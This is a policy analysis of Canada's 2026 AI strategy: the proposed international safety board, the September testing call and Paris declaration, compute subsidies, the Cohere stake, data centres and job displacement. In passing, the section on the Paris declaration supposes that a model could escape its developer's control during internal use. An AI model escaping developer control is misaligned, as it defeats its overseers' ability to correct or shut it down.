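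The emphasis changed in September 2026, after researchers at large AI companies issued a series of public warnings. Carney said it would make sense to have an international body for "technology stability", modelled on the Financial Stability Board. Solomon raised safety with ministers from other G20 countries on 18 September and discussed the proposed board with his G7 counterparts four days later. The board would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

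By November, Solomon was describing the board as a "cooperative mechanism" through which countries would work together on testing, evaluation, incident reporting and model release. This sounds more like a forum for governments than a laboratory that tests models itself. A laboratory would need access to the models and a large technical staff. The board was still a proposal on 10 November.

Carney chose the Financial Stability Board as his model, and he chaired it from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created the board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Its members look for risks to the financial system and agree on standards. But the board can't fine a bank or force a country to do anything. Its standards work because national regulators already have legal power over banks and can put them into effect.

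Canada has no regulator with similar power over frontier AI. If Carney and Solomon persuaded other countries to create their board, and it recommended delaying a dangerous model, Ottawa would have no frontier AI law to enforce the recommendation with. Modelling the board on the Financial Stability Board is therefore a reason to pass a domestic law as well as to create an international body.

### Two agreements in seven weeks

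Carney signed the call for mandatory testing that he and the other leaders launched at the UN General Assembly on 21 September. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) gives the number of countries as 20 and reports that the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI. Bengio addressed the UN Security Council the same week.

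On 9 November Canada joined a second agreement, the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. Companies signed this one too, and Britain, France and Japan joined, but the promises were weaker:

| | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, and the European Commission | Nine governments and nine companies |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with assessment by outside experts | Developers support independent evaluation where appropriate |
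| Serious incidents | Governments share reports | Signatories recognize the value of stronger reporting |
| International body | UN members consider a new one to set standards and verify compliance | Signatories explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |

The nine governments on the list accompanying the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. The list did not include Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

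The number of signatories depends on the version. The day before, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed only six governments, without Britain, Japan or Sierra Leone. It also listed the company Sakana AI and four civil society signatories, including LawZero and SaferAI, and remained open to new endorsements.

Developers agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting a model down, even during training or internal use. Internal use matters because a model could escape its developer's control before release. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which could help a small institute like CAISI learn from tests it cannot run itself.

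The declaration is not legally binding. The Dutch government classes it as a diplomatic statement, and the text contains no penalties and creates no body to check compliance. Its strictest promise is to ensure compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognized, which requires very little of a country that has no such standards for frontier models.

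### Can this work without a law or the United States?

Critics' main objection to the Paris declaration is that companies can break their promises without penalty. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quoted one reply to anyone wondering how well the industry's voluntary standards work: "Go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge". Before the shooting there, OpenAI had followed its own rules on contacting police, and those rules were inadequate. The comparison is imperfect because the case involved a company's handling of one user, not a model escaping control, but it shows what can happen when a company sets its own safety threshold and nobody outside can overrule it.

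Some AI safety groups, such as LawZero and SaferAI, signed the declaration. Even a weak agreement can give governments and researchers a common way to test models. Turning an existing voluntary practice into a legal duty may also be easier than creating the duty from scratch.

The government replies that it is acting on several fronts. Solomon points to the new money for CAISI and a regulator that will "have teeth to hold big tech accountable". In September he described Canada as "advocating alongside our partners" on safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*). But under C-34 and C-36, the regulator could not require a frontier developer to prove that a new model will stay under control.

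Canada has practical reasons to hesitate before passing its own law. Most frontier developers are American, and a company could respond to strict Canadian rules by withholding its models from Canada. The United States might also retaliate. In June 2025, Carney abandoned a tax on large digital companies after President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. A Canadian law could also do little about a model that an American company uses only internally.

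These arguments support a modest law better than they support no law. The European Union's AI Act already requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, including American companies, to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Canada could ask for the same evidence before a model goes on sale, which would cost companies little if they had already prepared it for Europe. Solomon accepts this principle for medical devices, whose makers must satisfy Health Canada wherever they are based.

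American opposition is a bigger problem for the international board. Governments can share test results and warnings without the United States, and American companies can take part voluntarily, as four did in Paris. But a board without the United States could not count on those companies to cooperate when its advice would hurt their business, such as a recommendation to delay a product while competitors released theirs. Like a Financial Stability Board without American bank regulators, it could describe risks but could not act where many of them arise.

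Carney and Solomon may get another opportunity in 2027, when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement. Canada will have a stronger case there for mandatory testing if it has begun to require it at home. So far, Carney's government has asked for such testing internationally but has not proposed a bill to require it in Canada.

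## Adoption and sovereignty: what the government funds, buys and builds

Carney's government is spending far more on spreading AI and building Canadian capacity than on testing models. *AI for All* adds $700 million to help smaller companies buy computing power, 14 times what it adds for CAISI. In October 2026 the government promised up to $1.6 billion to the AI developer Cohere.

The Government of Canada gives low literacy and low trust as the two main reasons for this spending. *AI for All* calls them "the binding constraints" on AI use. It cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries on AI training and literacy and 42nd on trust in AI systems. The planned remedies include free introductory courses, AI agents for all post-secondary students, and the privacy and online safety bills.

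The other reason is dependence on foreign suppliers, which has looked riskier since the trade conflict with the United States began. Department of Finance Canada's *Budget in brief* (2026) warns that the relationships behind Canada's prosperity "can no longer be taken as a given". Foreign firms own much of the computing capacity that Canadian companies and federal departments rely on, and the government fears that another country could restrict or cut off access to it.

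In BetaKit's *Q&A: Minister Evan Solomon on why Ottawa wants Canadians to adopt AI* (2026), Solomon compares promoting AI to bringing broadband to rural areas or giving every schoolchild a pencil. The comparison fits access better than demand, because rural households wanted broadband and couldn't get it, while 78% of the firms that don't use AI told Statistics Canada that they saw no benefit in it for their goods or services.

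### Can business use reach 60%?

Statistics Canada found that 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The government wants 60% to use it by 2034, which means raising adoption by a little over 5 percentage points a year on average.

The strategy's only later figure is that 14.5% of businesses planned to use AI by mid-2026. Even if all of them did, use would have risen by 2.5 percentage points in a year, about half the necessary pace. At that rate, about 35% of businesses would use AI in 2034.

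Adoption may well speed up, since new technologies often spread slowly at first. But 60% would be well above what the leading countries have reached so far. According to the strategy, 29% to 42% of small and medium-sized businesses use AI in the Nordic countries, compared with 26% in Germany, 18% in France and about 8% in Canada.

A looser definition of AI adoption would make the target much easier to meet and could decide whether the government succeeds. The 12% figure counts businesses that use AI to produce what they sell. Elsewhere in the strategy, the goal is for 60% of businesses to have "adopted AI tools", which could include a shop that uses a chatbot to write emails. Nearly half of small business owners have already experimented with generative AI.

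The 78% figure also casts doubt on the claim that trust and literacy are the main obstacles. The government calls this a "translation problem", meaning that firms need to see uses that fit their own work. Training could help with that, but a privacy law probably won't. Some of these firms may also be right that AI isn't worth the money for them.

To help firms find and pay for uses for AI, the Business Development Bank of Canada has a $500 million financing programme, and the strategy promises another $500 million through regional development agencies. Solomon appears to have launched the regional funding on 15 October, when he announced a $500 million round (MobileSyrup, *Federal government announces $500 million round of AI funding*, 2026). On the Prairies, the expanded programme covers five sectors and also helps Canadian AI companies find customers (Kervin, *Ottawa expands AI support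 across the Prairies*, 2026).

### Old and new money for computing power

Announcements about computing power often overlap, because new programmes draw on earlier budgets. Only the $700 million for the Compute Access Fund was clearly new money in *AI for All*:

| Item | Amount | New in June 2026? | Purpose and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Compute Strategy (2024) | About $2 billion | No | Private data centres, public supercomputing and the first $300 million of the Compute Access Fund |
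| Budget 2025 | About $926 million over five years | No | Large-scale public computing for AI |
| Compute Access Fund expansion | $700 million | Yes | Brings the fund to $1 billion |
| Public supercomputer | $890 million | No, it uses money from the 2024 and 2025 budgets | Applications opened in April 2026 |
| Budget 2026 | Not yet clear | Announced in November | Financial guarantees to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts (MW) |

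The government wants a "world-leading" supercomputer for researchers and smaller companies by 2031. It opened applications to build and run the machine on 15 April, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026). Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Canada needs a builder for one of the world’s most powerful supercomputers* that the winner will receive $890 million. As of early December, the government did not appear to have announced a builder.

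The Compute Access Fund already pays part of the cloud computing bills of companies with fewer than 500 employees that are developing AI products. In November Solomon raised the share it covers for customers of Canadian-owned providers from 67% to as much as 80%, while customers of other providers can get up to 50%, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access Fund* (2026).

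That difference is a strong incentive to buy Canadian. On a bill of $1 million, a company pays $500,000 if it uses an American cloud and $200,000 if it uses a Canadian one. A Canadian provider could therefore charge up to two and a half times as much as an American one without costing the customer more. The subsidy could help Canadian providers grow, but it also reduces the pressure to lower prices.

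The fund has been slow to commit its money. It launched in March 2025 and its first call closed that July, but the government did not announce the first 44 recipients until May 2026. The fund added 45 companies in November and has now committed $118 million, about 12% of the total. The current call, for health and life sciences companies, closes on 4 January 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*.

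Subsidies don't help a company that can't find computing power to buy. Data centre developers need customers to commit to large purchases in advance to get loans, and they prefer established foreign customers with good credit to Canadian startups. The Budget 2026 pledge addresses this with backstops, under which the government would cover some of the loss if buyers fell through, and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy capacity in advance. BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026) puts Canada's existing AI data centre capacity at 300 MW, so the pledged 500 MW would be a large addition. These guarantees cost little if demand keeps growing, but taxpayers could pay for unneeded computing power if demand falls.

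### Cohere as supplier and investment

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, makes language models for businesses and governments that want control over their data. In December 2024 Trudeau's government promised Cohere up to $240 million for computing power in a Canadian data centre run by the American company CoreWeave. Solomon's August 2025 agreement with Cohere on AI in the public service was a memorandum of understanding, which normally doesn't oblige a government to buy anything.

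The 2026 investment is much larger. On 29 October Carney announced that the government would buy shares in Cohere for up to $1.6 billion, alongside private investors such as NVIDIA, Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group. In return, Cohere promised at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada and at least $1.7 billion for additional computing infrastructure there by 2030, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Cohere will also keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters.

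The government will pay in stages and review Cohere's progress, so it can presumably withhold money if the company falls behind. It would lose that leverage after the last payment. According to *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026), the full financing round could reach $7 billion, which would make Ottawa's share of the new money about 23%.

Supporters see the stake as a way to keep a rare Canadian developer of large models from moving away or being sold. Taxpayers could profit from the investment or lose the money. The government now also has conflicting interests. Solomon is responsible for the privacy law Cohere must obey, ISED houses CAISI, and the public service is a potential customer. A finding that Cohere's models were unsafe could reduce the value of the government's shares.

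### AI in the public service

The strategy promises faster purchasing of AI through a new Office of Digital Transformation and a fellowship programme to bring technical experts into government. Public servants would remain responsible for "meaningful decisions". Buying from Canadian firms would give them revenue and a well-known customer to mention when they sell abroad.

In an October 2025 report on the tax agency's call centres, the Auditor General found that the agency's chatbot, Charlie, answered only two of six questions correctly, while other publicly available AI tools got five right. This seems to be the source of the 66% error rate that Michael Barrett put to Solomon. Six questions are too few to establish an error rate, but the results suggest that the agency had better options.

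Public service unions worry most about jobs. In 2025 the Canadian Association of Professional Employees, which represents federal translators, opposed plans to cut more than 300 positions at the Translation Bureau as departments used more machine translation. A rule requiring human oversight of important decisions doesn't settle this dispute, because a department can keep a human reviewer and still employ far fewer translators.

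### Research institutes and growth capital

Canada's older AI institutions mostly support research and help industry use it. Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton do research and train people, and CIFAR runs a programme that funds leading researchers at all three. The strategy would expand that programme from 130 researchers to nearly 200, and gives the institutes $130 million to turn research into companies. Scale AI, a federally supported industry group in Montreal, helps fund projects that use AI in areas such as farming. It is unrelated to the American data company of the same name.

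The new $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund is for AI companies that have outgrown startup funding. It can provide flexible financing and sometimes buy shares. Hemmadi and McIntyre (2026) report that it is meant to help keep these companies in Canada. According to the strategy, nearly 70% of Canadian-led startups end up with headquarters abroad. The investment in Cohere could be more than three times the size of the fund.

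### The dispute over data centres

In December 2024, Trudeau's government promised $15 billion in financing for data centres, but it never launched the programme, according to The Logic. Carney's government instead invited companies to submit proposals for large sovereign data centres between 15 January and 15 February 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* describes the next step as memoranda of understanding with promising projects. In May, the Government of Canada (2026) announced that it was advancing work with the telecommunications company TELUS under this call for proposals.

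When the strategy came out in June, companies had proposed 850 megawatts by 2030, with room to grow to 2.3 gigawatts. The government expects commercial users to need 5.5 gigawatts by 2030, so the 850 megawatts would meet about 15% of that. Foreign cloud companies would supply much of the rest.

Private investors would have to pay most of the cost. The law firm Torys (2026) cites an estimate by the investment company Brookfield that a large data centre costs about $10 million per megawatt and the computing equipment inside it costs more than $30 million per megawatt. At those prices, 850 MW would cost at least $34 billion. These figures may be in US dollars.

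People who live near proposed data centres object to their noise and their use of electricity and water. Solomon has said the government understands these concerns, according to Global News' *Ottawa lays out plan for AI data centres as community backlash grows*. The government argues that Canada is a good place to build because its cold climate makes cooling cheaper and more than 83% of its electricity comes from renewable and low-emission sources. But clean electricity can become more expensive for households if a utility has to build new power plants for a data centre and spreads the cost over all its customers.

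On 3 September Solomon published five principles for data centre companies. They must:

- create lasting local benefits;
- avoid shifting electricity costs to Canadians;
- minimize water use and environmental impacts;
- be transparent about local impacts;
- bring strategic value to Canada.

Companies that signed the data centre principles at their launch included Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada launches Canada’s Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* (2026). The department announced 19 more signatories later that month in *Government of Canada welcomes 19 additional signatories* (2026), bringing the total to 42. The Federation of Canadian Municipalities welcomed the principles as an important first step.

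Despite the word "must", the framework is voluntary, as CircleID's *Canada Sets National Principles for Responsible Data-Centre Development* notes. None of the five headings mentions noise. The Pembina Institute, an energy think tank, asks in *Canada has responsible data centre principles* whether Canada will put the principles into practice, and has published proposals for how governments, regulators and utilities could do so.

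The government responds that binding decisions belong to others. It calls data centre development "fundamentally local" and offers the principles as a baseline for provincial, municipal and Indigenous authorities. The government is mostly right, since provinces regulate electricity and municipalities control land use. However, a province that wants investment may hesitate to set stricter rules than its neighbours. Ottawa could also make the principles binding on any project that receives federal money or guarantees, without taking over provincial powers.

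### What counts as sovereign?

The government's standard of sovereignty varies. The Compute Access Fund pays its highest rate only for Canadian-owned providers, and the supercomputer must be Canadian-owned, but a data centre owned by Meta can meet the September principles. The strategy's general approach is to build important capabilities in Canada where possible and otherwise work with allies or buy what is on the market.

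Sovereignty is better judged by what a foreign government could do to each part of the system. Almost all advanced AI chips come from abroad, so an export ban could stop Canada from expanding its data centres or replacing old equipment, though chips already running there would normally keep working. A foreign-owned cloud is a more immediate risk, even when its servers are in Canada. American law can require American companies to hand over data they control wherever they store it, and Washington could order them to cut off a customer.

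A Canadian-owned data centre with American chips therefore offers real protection, though not independence. Open-source models can help too, because a company that has downloaded one can keep using it even if the developer withdraws it. The strategy supports them partly for this reason.

Foreign investors are a smaller problem as long as they hold minority stakes. NVIDIA's shares in Cohere don't entitle it to see customers' data, but Cohere probably depends on NVIDIA more for chips than for investment. Cohere's merger with the German company Aleph Alpha matters more for control. The combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026). Germany is also taking a symbolic one-euro stake with special rights, according to the German news report *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, which gives it a formal say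 in the company that is receiving Canada's $1.6 billion.

Carney and Solomon's plan includes working with other countries. Canada and Germany formed the Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to use common AI models, share infrastructure and agree on ways to evaluate AI. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, calls the approach "sovereignty through partnership" in the November press release from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* that Canada will also join a European supercomputer programme.

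Relying on several allies makes it harder for any one of them to put pressure on Canada. It doesn't make Canada less dependent on American chip companies, because Canada's European partners buy most of their AI chips from the same companies.

### Timelines and displaced workers

Kelly DeRidder's request for an operational plan with timelines points to a weakness in the strategy, which has dates for final results, such as the supercomputer in 2031 and 60% business use in 2034, but few for the steps in between. There is no interim target for business use, and the next federal election is due by 2029, so voters will have to judge the government on this target at least five years before its deadline.

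The government replies that AI changes too quickly for a fixed plan and promises to keep updating the strategy. It has met at least one of the strategy's deadlines. The finance department had until Budget 2026 to look for ways to encourage investment in new AI companies, and that budget included a tax incentive modelled on an American one for investors in small businesses. The pace of change is a good reason to revise targets, but it doesn't explain why so few of the programmes have start dates.

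The plans for workers who lose their jobs are less detailed. The government acknowledges that entry-level roles are shrinking but doesn't estimate how many jobs AI might eliminate. The strategy forecasts "up to 250,000" new jobs by 2031 in one section and "over 250,000" in another. The government separately promises up to 90,000 job opportunities, but half of these would come through student placements and summer jobs.

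For mid-career workers, the government promises to "assess" existing training and expand employer-led courses. It is also spending $50 million over five years on a better job-matching service and will use Statistics Canada data to track AI's effects on work. These measures could help someone who needs a new skill or doesn't know where to look for work, but they include no new income support for a laid-off worker who needs a year to retrain.

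The government's main reply is that it wants "pro-worker" AI, which helps employees do their jobs instead of replacing them. It cites an OECD survey in which 80% of manufacturing and finance workers who used AI said it had improved their performance. But a survey of people who use AI at work is weak evidence about those who have already lost their jobs to it. The government also has few ways to make companies choose the kind of AI it prefers. It could make keeping or retraining staff a condition of its adoption funding, but the strategy doesn't do so.
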